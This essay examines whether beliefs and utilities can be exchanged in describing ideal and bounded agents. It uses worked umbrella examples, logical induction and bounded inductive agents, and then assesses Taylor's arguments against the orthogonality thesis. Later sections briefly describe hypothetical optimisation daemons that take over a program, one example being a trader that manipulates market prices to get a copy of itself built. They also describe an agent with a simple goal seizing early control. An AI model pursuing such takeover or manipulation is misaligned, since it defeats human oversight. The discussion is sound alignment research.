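The woman in the corridor had a false belief about the passage, but she planned perfectly given that belief. Real people also forget things, misjudge odds and run out of time. Taylor argues that because several belief–utility pairs fit an ideal agent, several probably fit a limited agent too. That could be true even if reweighting fails for limited agents, because an observer who doesn't know what mistakes an agent makes has extra ways to explain its behaviour. So whether a limited agent fits more than one description is a separate question from whether a theorist can still change its probabilities, adjust its utilities to match and predict exactly the same behaviour.

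### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain a person's behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, bad habits and errors. A planner and a reward function fit her if together they produce her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows this policy completely, so he has nothing more to learn by watching her.

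Suppose a woman carries an umbrella on rainy days and leaves it at home on dry ones, except that she always leaves it at home on Mondays. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry without carrying an umbrella needlessly, and that she is forgetful on Mondays. But all of these descriptions fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses well, but forgets the umbrella on Mondays | Staying dry, and not carrying an umbrella needlessly |
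| Always chooses the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever her policy prescribes, 0 for anything else |
| Always chooses the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever her policy prescribes, 0 for anything else |
| Follows her policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Pursues the opposite of the reward, but forgets the umbrella on Mondays | Getting wet, and carrying an umbrella needlessly |

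If we assume she always chooses the highest reward, she makes no mistakes, so she wanted to get wet on Monday. If we assume she always chooses the lowest reward, everything she does is a mistake. Any reward function will fit her behavior, because a theorist can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and follows her policy.

Unlike in the corridor, an observer would learn nothing more by swapping the buttons, because her policy already specifies what she would do after a swap. A helper also can't avoid the risk of a large loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem about regret, the value a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have on any reward function. A helper that knows only her policy can't rule out that she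 has this reward function.

### Why the simplest description may be the wrong one

Pairs that look contrived, such as those with a reward for "whatever her policy prescribes", are among the simplest by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann use. That measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better, therefore does not rule these pairs out.

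The proof has two steps. First, a program that contains any fitting planner and reward can produce her policy by running the planner on the reward, so her policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest fitting pair. Second, a program that contains her policy needs only a few more lines to define a reward of 1 for following it and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The contrived pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest fitting pair.

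Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the description most people would accept is much more complex, because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person may change her mind. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, the participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their answers after hearing an argument.

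Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the pair with a reward of 0, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the pairs whose planner simply picks the highest or lowest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count running time, and find that the contrived pairs still score well if the planner has access to the reward function's source code.

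Critics have objected that this reasoning would discredit simplicity in physics too. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty void with a law that lists every later event, yet most people think simplicity favours the usual laws. The critics also point out that a complex description may be no more complex than the policy it explains. If people's behaviour results from real desires and habits of thought, the shortest program for that behaviour might contain those desires and habits. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program plus a few lines.

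This is a good objection to the claim about complexity, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture, but it does not solve the problem of reversed rewards. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the hypothesis that a woman wants to get wet and pursues the opposite of what she wants is about as simple as the hypothesis that she wants to stay dry. Occam's razor could still favour the shorter hypothesis, but the choice of programming language can change a program's length by more than a few symbols, and there is no agreed way to choose the language.

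People attribute goals to one another and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An observer can't obtain these assumptions from behaviour alone.

One of their examples does involve beliefs. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. The cards make it very unlikely that Bob has four tens, but he has been playing confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and believe, based on his manner, that he has the four tens. These two descriptions are not equivalent pairs of beliefs and utilities, because multiplying utilities by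 positive factors cannot turn a wish to win into a wish to lose. If Alice saw Bob's cards before deciding, an observer could tell from her choice which description was right.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore strongly support the claim that many descriptions fit a limited agent. But these descriptions exist because the observer does not know the agent's planner, or method of choosing, and the proof does not involve offsetting a change in probabilities with a change in utilities. To find out whether a limited agent still allows such offsetting changes, we have to hold its planner fixed and vary only its beliefs and utilities.

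### Noisy choices

Reweighting multiplies the product of probability and utility in every world by the same factor, 1/Z. If an agent's method uses only these products, reweighting can affect its behaviour only through that factor. The exchange may fail if the agent also uses its probabilities separately, for example to decide which worlds to think about.

The noisy agent that Cao and colleagues studied is a common model of a limited agent. In a single decision, she chooses each act with a probability proportional to

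e^(EU(a)/λ)

where λ measures her randomness, as before. In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 and leaving it 8. With λ = 2, the agent leaves it 73 per cent of the time.

Taylor's version of reweighting divides both expected utilities by 1.2, to 5 and about 6.7. If λ stays at 2, the agent now leaves the umbrella only 70 per cent of the time, because the difference between the acts' expected utilities is smaller relative to the noise. Dividing λ by 1.2 as well restores the 73 per cent. The theorist does not need to adjust the noise if he chooses factors that make Z equal to 1.

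New evidence complicates this, because it changes the factor by which the original and reweighted expected utilities differ. That makes no difference to an ideal agent's choices, but it does to a noisy agent's. The next table uses the pair with a 0.5 credence in rain, and the earlier forecaster, who is right 80 per cent of the time:

| Forecast | Original pair leaves umbrella | Reweighted pair leaves umbrella, with λ = 2 | λ that would make them match |
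|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 2 |
| Rain | 38% | 42% | 1.28 |
| Dry | 85% | 91% | 2.72 |

An observer who knew that the agent's noise was constant could therefore tell these pairs apart by watching her respond to forecasts, which is impossible with an ideal agent. But he would have to assume this, much as Savage's theorist had to assume that a prize had a constant value. He would also have to assume that the noise affected a separate choice after each forecast. If she instead made one noisy choice between complete plans before hearing any forecast, the same λ would fit both pairs.

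### An agent that imagines one world

In an invented example with the same umbrella figures, an agent cannot calculate averages. She instead imagines one world, drawn at random according to her beliefs, and does whatever would be best in it.

With a 0.2 credence in rain, she imagines rain 20 per cent of the time and carries the umbrella; otherwise she imagines dry weather and leaves it at home. The reweighted pair has a 0.5 credence in rain. Carrying the umbrella is still better in rain (2.4 against 0), and leaving it is still better in dry weather (16 against 9.6), so she now leaves it only 50 per cent of the time.

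The new utilities cannot compensate for the new beliefs, because dividing every utility in a world by the same positive number never changes which act is best in that world. The usual asymmetry is reversed. An observer who knows which act she considers best in each kind of weather can infer her credence in rain from how often she carries the umbrella, but he can learn hardly anything about her utilities. She would behave the same way whether staying dry in rain was worth 6 or 600 to her.

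The difference shrinks if she imagines many worlds and chooses the act with the best average over them:

| Worlds imagined | Original pair leaves umbrella | Reweighted pair leaves umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With 100 worlds she is close to an ideal agent, and the two pairs are almost impossible to distinguish in this decision.

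Some agents that sample worlds still behave the same after the exchange. Suppose the agent imagines rain and dry weather equally often, whatever she believes, and multiplies each action's utility in the imagined world by that world's probability. Under either pair of beliefs and utilities, carrying the umbrella scores 1.2 when she imagines rain, and leaving it scores 8 when she imagines dry weather. She behaves the same way under both pairs because she uses her beliefs only in these products.

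### Paying for attention

Economists use the term rational inattention for models in which an agent can learn about the world but has to pay for the information. A common measure of information is the reduction in entropy, where

H = −Σ P(w) log₂ P(w)

is the agent's uncertainty in bits. Someone who thinks rain has a probability of 0.5 needs one bit to find out for certain whether it will rain. At 0.2 she is less uncertain to begin with, and needs only about 0.72 bits.

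In the umbrella example, reweighting preserves the benefit of information but changes how much utility the agent gives up to get it. Certainty about the weather raises her expected utility from 8 to 9.2 under both pairs, a gain of 1.2. Suppose each bit of information she acquires lowers her utility by 1.4, and she must either find out for certain or learn nothing. With a credence of 0.2, finding out would lower her utility by about 1.01, less than the gain, so she finds out. With a credence of 0.5, it would lower her utility by 1.4, more than the gain, so she doesn't.

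The theorist could restore the match by charging her 1.01 in both cases, but the price would then depend on a credence that he no longer attributes to her. This problem does not arise if the price does not depend on her beliefs, as with a fixed fee for a forecast.

In many of these models, the agent can also pay for partial information. Her best policy in world w is then to choose each act with a probability proportional to

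p(a) × e^(U(o(a, w))/λ)

where p(a) is how often she chooses the act overall and λ is the price of information, measured with natural logarithms. With λ = 4, the original agent leaves her umbrella at home on about 70 per cent of rainy days. The reweighted agent does so on about 97 per cent. She pays almost no attention to the weather, so an observer who knew λ and could compare her choices on rainy and dry days would be able to tell the pairs apart.

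### Departures from a default

In the formula for an inattentive agent, p(a) works like a habit, although it is a result of her beliefs and utilities. Other models start with a habit, called a default policy. The agent does what the default prescribes unless she makes an effort to depart from it, and the effort costs more the further she departs. If d(a) is the default probability of an act and π(a) the probability she actually gives it, she maximises

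Σ π(a) × EU(a) − λ × Σ π(a) log[π(a)/d(a)]

The solution is to make π(a) proportional to

d(a) × e^(EU(a)/λ)

If the default does not depend on her beliefs, reweighting works as it did for the noisy agent, with the same adjustment to λ. But the theorist can now make another exchange. He can multiply the default probability of an act by any positive number, subtract λ times the logarithm of that number from the act's utility in every world, and rescale the defaults so that they add up to 1. Her behaviour does not change. With λ = 2, all of these descriptions fit a woman who leaves her umbrella at home 73 per cent of the time:

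| Default chance of leaving it | EU(carry) | EU(leave) | Actual chance of leaving it | Chance if λ is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 8 | 73% | 88% |
| 73% | 6 | 6 | 73% | 73% |
| 90% | 6 | 3.6 | 73% | 45% |

An agent who leaves her umbrella behind may prefer to leave it, may have no preference but a habit of leaving it, or may prefer to carry it but have a strong habit of leaving it. The theorist can switch between these explanations while attributing the same credence in rain to her.

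The last column suggests a test. If an observer can make it easier for her to depart from habit, for instance by giving her more time to think, he can see whether she moves towards leaving the umbrella or carrying it. The test works only if the extra time lowers λ without changing the default. If the default also changed, several explanations would again fit her behaviour.

### Logical induction

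All these agents can at least assign probabilities that obey the laws of probability, but even that is too demanding when the question is mathematical. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent who has not calculated the digit can meet this requirement only by luck.

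*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. Taylor, a co-author, uses logical induction as the main model of bounded rationality in her essay. The algorithm works like a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on a given day is the algorithm's probability for the sentence. A separate process slowly publishes proofs. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on past and present prices.

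Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" were 50 cents every day. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, make 50 cents on each new share. Its profits would have no upper limit, although it had risked only a limited amount. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose one buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If a proof then shows that at least one of A and B is true, the shares are worth at least $10 together.

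*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) calls a market a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and has a finite tolerance for risk earns unlimited profits from it. Its pricing algorithm requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a sentence such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents" might have no stable price. A trader might buy shares in that sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell them at any price from 50 cents up. If the trader's orders vary continuously, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

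The prices of a logical inductor converge to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways in which sentences could be true or false, with provable sentences at 1 and refutable ones at 0. Its prices often reflect a pattern long before the individual cases have been proved. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a given distant digit is a 7. But Garrabrant and colleagues provide no useful bounds on how long any of this takes, and they describe the algorithm as impractical.

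Some sentences are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Their prices also converge, but to limits strictly between 0 and 1. The limits must be consistent with those of other sentences, but this requirement does not fully determine them, so two logical inductors can end up with different probabilities for the same undecidable sentence. These probabilities resemble the freely chosen priors of an ideal Bayesian agent.

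A logical inductor has beliefs but no utilities to exchange for them. The dollars in the market measure how well the traders predict, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions. A theorist could add a utility function and have an agent choose acts using the market's prices as probabilities. On any one day, multiplying the prices of some cases and dividing the matching utilities by the same factors would leave the agent's choice unchanged.

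The new prices might not belong to a logical inductor, though. Suppose the agent gives an even chance to each distant digit of π being odd, and the theorist doubles the odds for all of them, so that each share costs 67 cents. If half of these digits are odd, a careful trader could keep selling the shares for an average profit of 17 cents each. The theorist would be describing an agent who never learns how often digits are odd and whose utilities happen to make up for the mistake. Changing the odds of a single undecidable sentence does not give traders this opportunity, because no proof will ever settle the bet. But the agent may not know which sentences are undecidable, so she may not know which of her probabilities the theorist could change without creating the opportunity.

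### Bounded rational inductive agents

A logical inductor's probabilities are also hard to use for decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that maximising expected utility with these probabilities fails because of a problem with claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent can avoid this problem by sometimes choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think a theory of rationality should require that.

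Their own theory concerns an agent that faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers many hypotheses, which are simple programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
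- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total promised.

Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a sure reward, which varies from round to round, and a reward equal to some distant binary digit of π. In ideal Bayesian theory, the right choice depends on the digit, which may be impossible to calculate in practice. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and predicts exactly that amount. The prediction is always correct, so the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually be at least as high as the sure reward. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and predicts slightly less than 1/2. If nobody can predict the digits with the available computing power, following this recommendation earns more on average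 than predicted, so the agent's estimate must also approach at least 1/2. The agent must then earn what it estimates, so it must almost always take the sure reward when it is above 1/2 and the digit when it is below.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can run such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses for each decision. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that keep overestimating the reward lose money, and none can bid more than it has. Each also gets a small allowance, so it has further chances to bid. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

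The two conditions concern the agent's estimate for the option it chooses and the rewards it receives from outside. They do not mention probabilities of worlds. An estimate of 0.6 could stand for a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a 60 per cent chance of a reward of 1, and the theory does not require the agent to represent the difference. Oesterheld and colleagues say that these agents are not based on expected utility maximisation, although they do maximise expected utility where this is feasible. For example, they learn to value a lottery at its average reward, including one that is not truly random but looks random to an agent with their computing power.

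A theorist can still describe such an agent with beliefs and utilities, but experience limits how far one can be exchanged for the other. Suppose it rains unpredictably on one morning in five and the agent decides every day whether to take the umbrella. On the reweighted description, the agent gives rain a credence of 0.5, and leaving the umbrella is worth 16 on a dry morning and 0 on a rainy one. (Dividing the utilities by 20 would bring them into the required range.) The agent therefore estimates that leaving the umbrella is worth 8, but four mornings in five are dry, so leaving it earns an average of 12.8. A hypothesis that promised 12 for leaving the umbrella would keep outbidding the agent's estimate, and the average reward would be at least what it promised. To satisfy the second condition, the agent would have to raise its estimate to about 12.8, as if its credence in rain were 0.2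 again.

The new rewards would then no longer produce the old choices. Suppose the agent could take a taxi, worth 9 in any weather on the original scale. The original agent would learn to take it, since leaving the umbrella and walking is worth only 8. With the reweighted rewards, the taxi is worth 3.6 in rain and 14.4 on a dry morning. Its average of 12.24 is now lower than that of walking without the umbrella, so the agent would learn to leave the umbrella and walk.

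These limits depend on repetition, because both conditions concern the long run and allow the agent any finite number of bad estimates. If the agent faces a kind of decision only once, such as whether to emigrate, the theory does not restrict what the agent expects, and a theorist can choose any combination of probabilities and rewards to explain its estimate.

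## Does the result count against the orthogonality thesis?

Taylor uses the interchangeability of beliefs and utilities to argue against the orthogonality thesis, roughly the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal. The thesis matters to people who worry about advanced AI because, if it is true, making a machine more intelligent will not by itself give it better goals.

### Orthogonal, diagonal and oblique

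Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "orthogonality thesis", claims in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, a highly intelligent machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

Taylor finds the words "in principle" ambiguous, because they could mean only that such a machine is possible, even if nobody is ever likely to build one. She therefore uses two versions of the thesis that Yudkowsky distinguished. Weak orthogonality is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. Strong orthogonality is the claim that giving an intelligent agent a goal adds no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. For example, a machine that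 wants to factor enormous numbers will struggle, but so would a machine that somebody paid to factor them.

Taylor interprets the strong version in terms of program length. Suppose a program for general intelligence takes a million lines and a description of some goal takes 500. An intelligent agent with that goal should then need about 1,000,500 lines, plus a fixed number to join the two parts, and so should an agent with any other goal that takes 500 lines to describe. If some goals could reuse parts of the intelligence program, they would need fewer extra lines, and strong orthogonality would be false.

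The two versions are easy to confuse. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim about what is possible and then reason as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated. According to the essay, this makes hostile AI seem more likely than it is.

The diagonality thesis, at the opposite extreme, holds that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor formulated it from the writings of the philosopher Nick Land, who called his alternative to orthogonality a diagonal. She rejects it because even an ideal Bayesian agent can have any utility function and any prior about matters it cannot test.

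Taylor's own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that diagonality and strong orthogonality are both false. She thinks an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but different agents' values need not end up the same. On her view, agents do not split into beliefs that converge with intelligence and values that are independent of it. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, which would be almost diagonal, though she says it is unclear what question she is answering. One commenter guessed 60 degrees.

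### Two arguments against strong orthogonality

Taylor's main argument from decision theory is that it is awkward to combine low intelligence with a proper utility function, or high intelligence with preferences far from fitting one. An agent with little intelligence cannot calculate expected utilities in a complicated world, and its preferences probably violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A very intelligent agent would tend to correct such violations, since other agents could exploit them to take its money. If she is right, strong orthogonality is false. She thinks the argument also casts doubt on weak orthogonality, because incoherent preferences may limit how intelligent an agent can become.

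This argument is about the form of an agent's values and leaves their content open. Suppose a machine prefers paperclips to staples, staples to coins and coins to paperclips. It can remove the circle by reversing any one of these preferences, and its choice determines whether it ends up liking paperclips, staples or coins best. Greater intelligence may lead it to reverse one without determining which. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger language models rank outcomes more consistently fits this argument, but we could not infer from consistency alone what those models will want.

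A defender of orthogonality could therefore limit the thesis to goals that a utility function can express. That would give up very little, since having as many paperclips as possible is such a goal.

One commenter on Taylor's essay could not see why anyone would think decision theory supported orthogonality. The axioms require an agent's beliefs and values to have a certain joint form, which the commenter calls "a rather undifferentiated blob" and a weak constraint, but they do not rule out other constraints on the agent. Taylor replied that she was arguing against orthogonality, and that the people she had in mind notice that a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would be equally coherent. The comment is right about what the axioms can establish, and it applies to arguments both for and against orthogonality, because a theory that permits every utility function does not indicate which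 ones intelligent agents are likely to have.

The argument from belief–value duality is separate, and Taylor considers it the weaker of the two. It has four steps:

1. Several belief–utility pairs fit the behaviour of an ideal agent.
2. Several pairs therefore probably fit the behaviour of a limited agent as well.
3. Strong orthogonality is implausible for beliefs, including priors.
4. Because beliefs and values are exchangeable, strong orthogonality is also implausible for values.

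### How different are the alternative descriptions?

The claim about ideal agents is true, but the alternative pairs of beliefs and utilities may be too similar to support the argument. Suppose a paperclip maximiser thinks there is an even chance of an iron shortage. A theorist can instead describe it as 90 per cent sure of a shortage, if he also says that each paperclip is worth nine times as much to it without a shortage as with one. On both descriptions, it wants more paperclips whether or not iron is scarce. Redescribing an agent in this way never reverses its ranking of outcomes within a world, so it cannot turn a paperclip maximiser into a staple maximiser.

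Several descriptions probably fit a limited agent too, but Taylor's argument also requires that beliefs and utilities can be exchanged without changing the agent's behaviour. Reweighting achieves this for only some limited agents, and not, for example, for the one that imagines a single world before each choice.

None of this counts against weak orthogonality, which only requires that certain agents can exist. If somebody could build a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser, describing it in a second way would not make it impossible to build. Taylor herself gives the apparent possibility of such machines as a reason to reject diagonality.

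### Do changing beliefs make values change?

Strong orthogonality for beliefs, the claim that it is no harder to build an intelligent agent with one belief than with another, is clearly false for many beliefs. A machine that was certain iron floats would have to explain away every experiment to the contrary, and ships it designed on that assumption would sink. But if no evidence could show whether the number of stars is even, two machines could disagree about it forever and be equally good at everything else.

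Even where beliefs do change with intelligence, reweighting does not transfer the change to values. The agent with the umbrella again hears a forecast of rain from a forecaster who is right 80 per cent of the time. The table gives three descriptions of her, and each correctly predicts that she will now carry the umbrella. Leaving it at home in the rain has a utility of 0 in all three.

| Description | P(rain), before and after | Carry, rain | Carry, dry | Leave, dry |
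|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.2, then 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Reweighted pair | 0.5, then 0.8 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 16 |
| New factors after the forecast | 0.2 both times | 6, then 15 | 6, then 3.75 | 10, then 6.25 |

In the first two rows, the forecast changes her credence but none of her utilities. Reweighting gives her different utilities, but the forecast does not change those either. The same is true of the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation, since learning does not change the value of any fully specified world.

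In the last row, her values do change, because the theorist keeps her credence in rain at 0.2 and describes the forecast as making her care more about what happens if it rains. To reach Taylor's conclusion this way, we would also have to assume that the theorist may choose new factors every time the agent learns something. But a defender of strong orthogonality could then do the same and choose the first row, where the agent's values never change. Allowing both choices would suggest that there is no definite answer to whether values change with intelligence, which doesn't show that they do.

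Taylor's more extreme version, in which all agents maximise the same quantity U, also does not show that values change. It turns the goal of making paperclips into a belief that paperclips produce U. If no evidence bears on this belief, a more intelligent agent has no obvious reason to revise it. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can even use this version against her. If a machine gives up paperclips for poetry after years of reflection, they can say that its values stayed the same, because it always wanted U and changed its mind about how to produce it.

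The word "belief" therefore seems to have two meanings in the argument. Beliefs about iron and rain change as an agent learns, but the utilities that replace them in the exchange stay fixed. Beliefs about U can contain the agent's whole goal, but there is little reason to expect them to converge.

### Priors that reasoning never changes

Taylor anticipates part of this objection. Someone might say that an agent's values and some of its beliefs are independent of intelligence, and that only its other beliefs change. The agent's prior about the number of stars would then belong with its values, and exchanging one for the other would show nothing about how values respond to learning.

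She doubts that anyone can divide a realistic agent in this way, mainly because of logical induction, the market for mathematical sentences. Undecidable sentences, which look like good candidates for the unchanging portion because no proof ever settles their prices, are hard to identify in advance. Their prices also tend to change predictably over time as they become consistent with one another.

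The difficulty of recognising undecidable sentences is weak evidence for her view, because an agent could have an unchanging part that nobody knew how to find. The movement of the prices is better evidence, because the agent acts on its current prices. The prices do converge eventually, and a defender could call their limits the agent's real prior, but those limits would be hard to work out beforehand.

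Taylor suggests extending this to values by adding symbols for utility to the language in which the market trades. Suppose the market of the machine with circular preferences prices "paperclips have more utility than staples", "staples have more than coins" and "coins have more than paperclips" at 90 cents each. At most two of these sentences can be true. Once a proof of this appears, a trader can sell one share in each for a total of $2.70 and never have to pay out more than $2. To stop traders from making money like this, the three prices must fall until they add up to no more than $2.

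If the machine uses these prices as its values, it has changed its values by thinking. Logic does not determine which price should fall the most, so two such machines might end up preferring different things. Taylor calls this kind of change oblique.

The result shows that one way of building an agent would give it oblique values. Strong orthogonality could still be true if other designs were no harder to build. A designer could, for instance, keep the utilities in a list that no trader can alter and use the market only for predictions. Taylor thinks such simple separations tend to break down when the machine has enough computing power. Part of the program, which AI alignment researchers call an optimisation daemon, may develop goals of its own and take over. For example, a trader might manipulate the market's probabilities so that somebody builds a copy of the trader in the real world.

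Taylor's examples are mostly hypothetical designs. One commenter is confident that an agent could have something like an immune system against daemons, and so thinks weak orthogonality holds despite her arguments. The commenter also says we are far from being able to calculate which goals different methods of building agents would tend to produce. Strong orthogonality depends partly on the result of that calculation.

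Taylor is a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment. She reports that researchers there tried for some time to find a Bayesian interpretation of logical induction and failed. If they had succeeded, it would be more plausible that a designer could specify an agent's prior about mathematics once and never revise it.

Her argument also implies that, even if values can be separated from beliefs, two machines with the same values can act differently because of beliefs that no evidence can settle. Suppose both machines want to reduce suffering, and no evidence can settle whether a certain kind of computer program suffers. Running one would bring a benefit of 5 units of utility, but would do 10 units of harm if the program suffers. The first machine gives suffering a probability of 0.9, expects 9 units of harm and refuses to run it.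 The second gives it a probability of 0.01, expects 0.1 units of harm and runs it.

A designer who checked only the machines' goals would miss this difference. A theorist could also describe the second machine as sharing the first one's credence of 0.9 but caring almost 900 times less about everything that happens in worlds where such programs suffer. The second machine's prior therefore affects its behaviour as a difference in goals would. This gives designers good reason to attend to priors that evidence will never correct, as Taylor recommends, but neither machine's values have to change as it becomes more intelligent.

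### The aliens who pay for paperclips

Taylor also argues that a well-known case for orthogonality depends on the same exchange. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that aliens credibly offer a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. They could estimate how many a given plan would produce and search for plans that produce more. A machine that ran the same search and followed the best plan it found would be a paperclip maximiser, even if it had no interest in money.

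She largely accepts this, but points out that Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine believing that paperclips lead to something they already want, presumably because it is hard to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake. If this strange belief is a fair substitute for a strange desire, she says, people who find his case convincing should take her duality argument more seriously.

But Yudkowsky needs less from the exchange than she does. He argues that planning how to make paperclips is equally hard whether an agent wants the money or the paperclips. This supports the claim that an agent could pursue paperclips as competently as wealth, and it does not require the two motives to respond to new information in the same way.

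They would often respond differently to the same news. Suppose a woman gives the offer a 10 per cent chance of being genuine. Each paperclip is then worth $100,000 to her on average, so she opens a factory. Later she learns that these aliens have never paid anybody, and her credence falls to one in a hundred million. A paperclip is now worth one cent to her on average, and if it costs two cents to make, she closes the factory. A true paperclip maximiser who learned the same thing would have no reason to stop.

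Taylor prefers a version in which the payment comes in the distant future, perhaps in another universe. The belief then resembles a final goal more closely, because evidence about the payment is harder to get. She expects that intelligent agents would still revise their opinions about which aliens were honest and capable, and about what the aliens would accept as a paperclip, without all reaching the same conclusion. This would be an oblique change in beliefs about payment. To infer an oblique change in the maximiser's desire for paperclips, we would have to assume that the desire also responds to reasoning about aliens, and nothing in the case suggests that it does.

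### When the agent's concepts change

In all these examples, the agent begins with a complete list of worlds and outcomes, and learning only changes the probabilities it assigns to them. Another of Taylor's arguments does not assume this. Intelligent agents sometimes revise their ontology (their theory of what kinds of things exist), and a utility function may rely on concepts from the old ontology.

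Suppose the paperclip maximiser learns chemistry and discovers that it could make molecules shaped like paperclips. Its utility function gives a value to pieces of bent wire that hold paper together, but does not cover molecules. The machine should make the molecules by the trillion if they count as paperclips, and keep its wire factories if they don't. The old function does not determine whether they count, so the machine's values must become more definite as it learns, in one direction or the other.

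This supplies the missing connection between intelligence and values without relying on any exchange between beliefs and utilities. Taylor says every known method of carrying a utility function over to a new ontology is unsatisfactory in some way, although she would change her mind if somebody found a good one. She compares the problem to having a plan of a house that turns out to have more rooms, connected in different ways. One can match the plan to the house only by distorting the plan. A new theory that only added detail to the old one would cause no distortion, but she thinks physics has not developed like that. A commenter replied that the lack of a solution so far is only weak evidence that none exists.

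The argument also avoids a traditional defence of orthogonality, which rests on Hume's observation that facts alone do not imply what ought to be. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* reports that 2025 work by Yudkowsky and a co-author supports this reasoning about a fully amoral superintelligence. The essay finds the reasoning strong for an agent's final goal but weak for how the agent would pursue that goal. The molecules raise a different problem, because chemistry shows that the machine's old goal was not clear enough to determine what it should do, without giving it a new one.

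*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes the goals an outside observer attributes to an agent from those the agent represents in its own model of the world. A worm with 302 neurons may avoid heat and cold, but it cannot want a job because it has no concept of one. Some goals therefore require a certain level of intelligence. The essay also argues that some concepts may be too large even for a superintelligence, because an agent is always smaller than its world.

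A commenter defended strong orthogonality by counting the complexity of a concept as part of the goal's computational tractability, which the thesis already exempts. This is a reasonable reading of the exemption, and it accounts for the worm example. But the more kinds of difficulty a defender includes under tractability, the less the thesis rules out. Another commenter argued similarly about undecidable sentences, suggesting that a goal that depends on one inherits its difficulty.

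### Selection among goals

*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* also suggests a cause for the correlation between intelligence and goals. Evolution favours animals that spread their genes, but the animals' own goals are food, safety and mates, and their model of the world is suited to getting them. Training may similarly shape an AI system's goals and its model of the world together. The essay presents this as good news for alignment, because it narrows the range of agents that training is likely to produce.

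*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, another essay from 2026, accepts Taylor's obliqueness thesis and argues for something closer to Land's diagonal. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but disputes the empirical claim that agents with simple, arbitrary goals are a plausible result of realistic training, competition and self-modification. Such an agent would have to translate "paperclip" into each new theory of the world it adopted, and might lose to competitors that valued intelligence and power for their own sake. The essay does not predict that the winners would be kind to human beings.

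Whether selection has this effect depends on the circumstances. A paperclip maximiser can also acquire knowledge and resources to help it make paperclips, so its only necessary disadvantage is the effort of translation, which might be small. The essay takes seriously the possibility that one agent with a simple goal could gain control early and prevent further competition. It replies that staying in control would still take a great deal of intelligence, but this does not show that the agent's goal would have to change.

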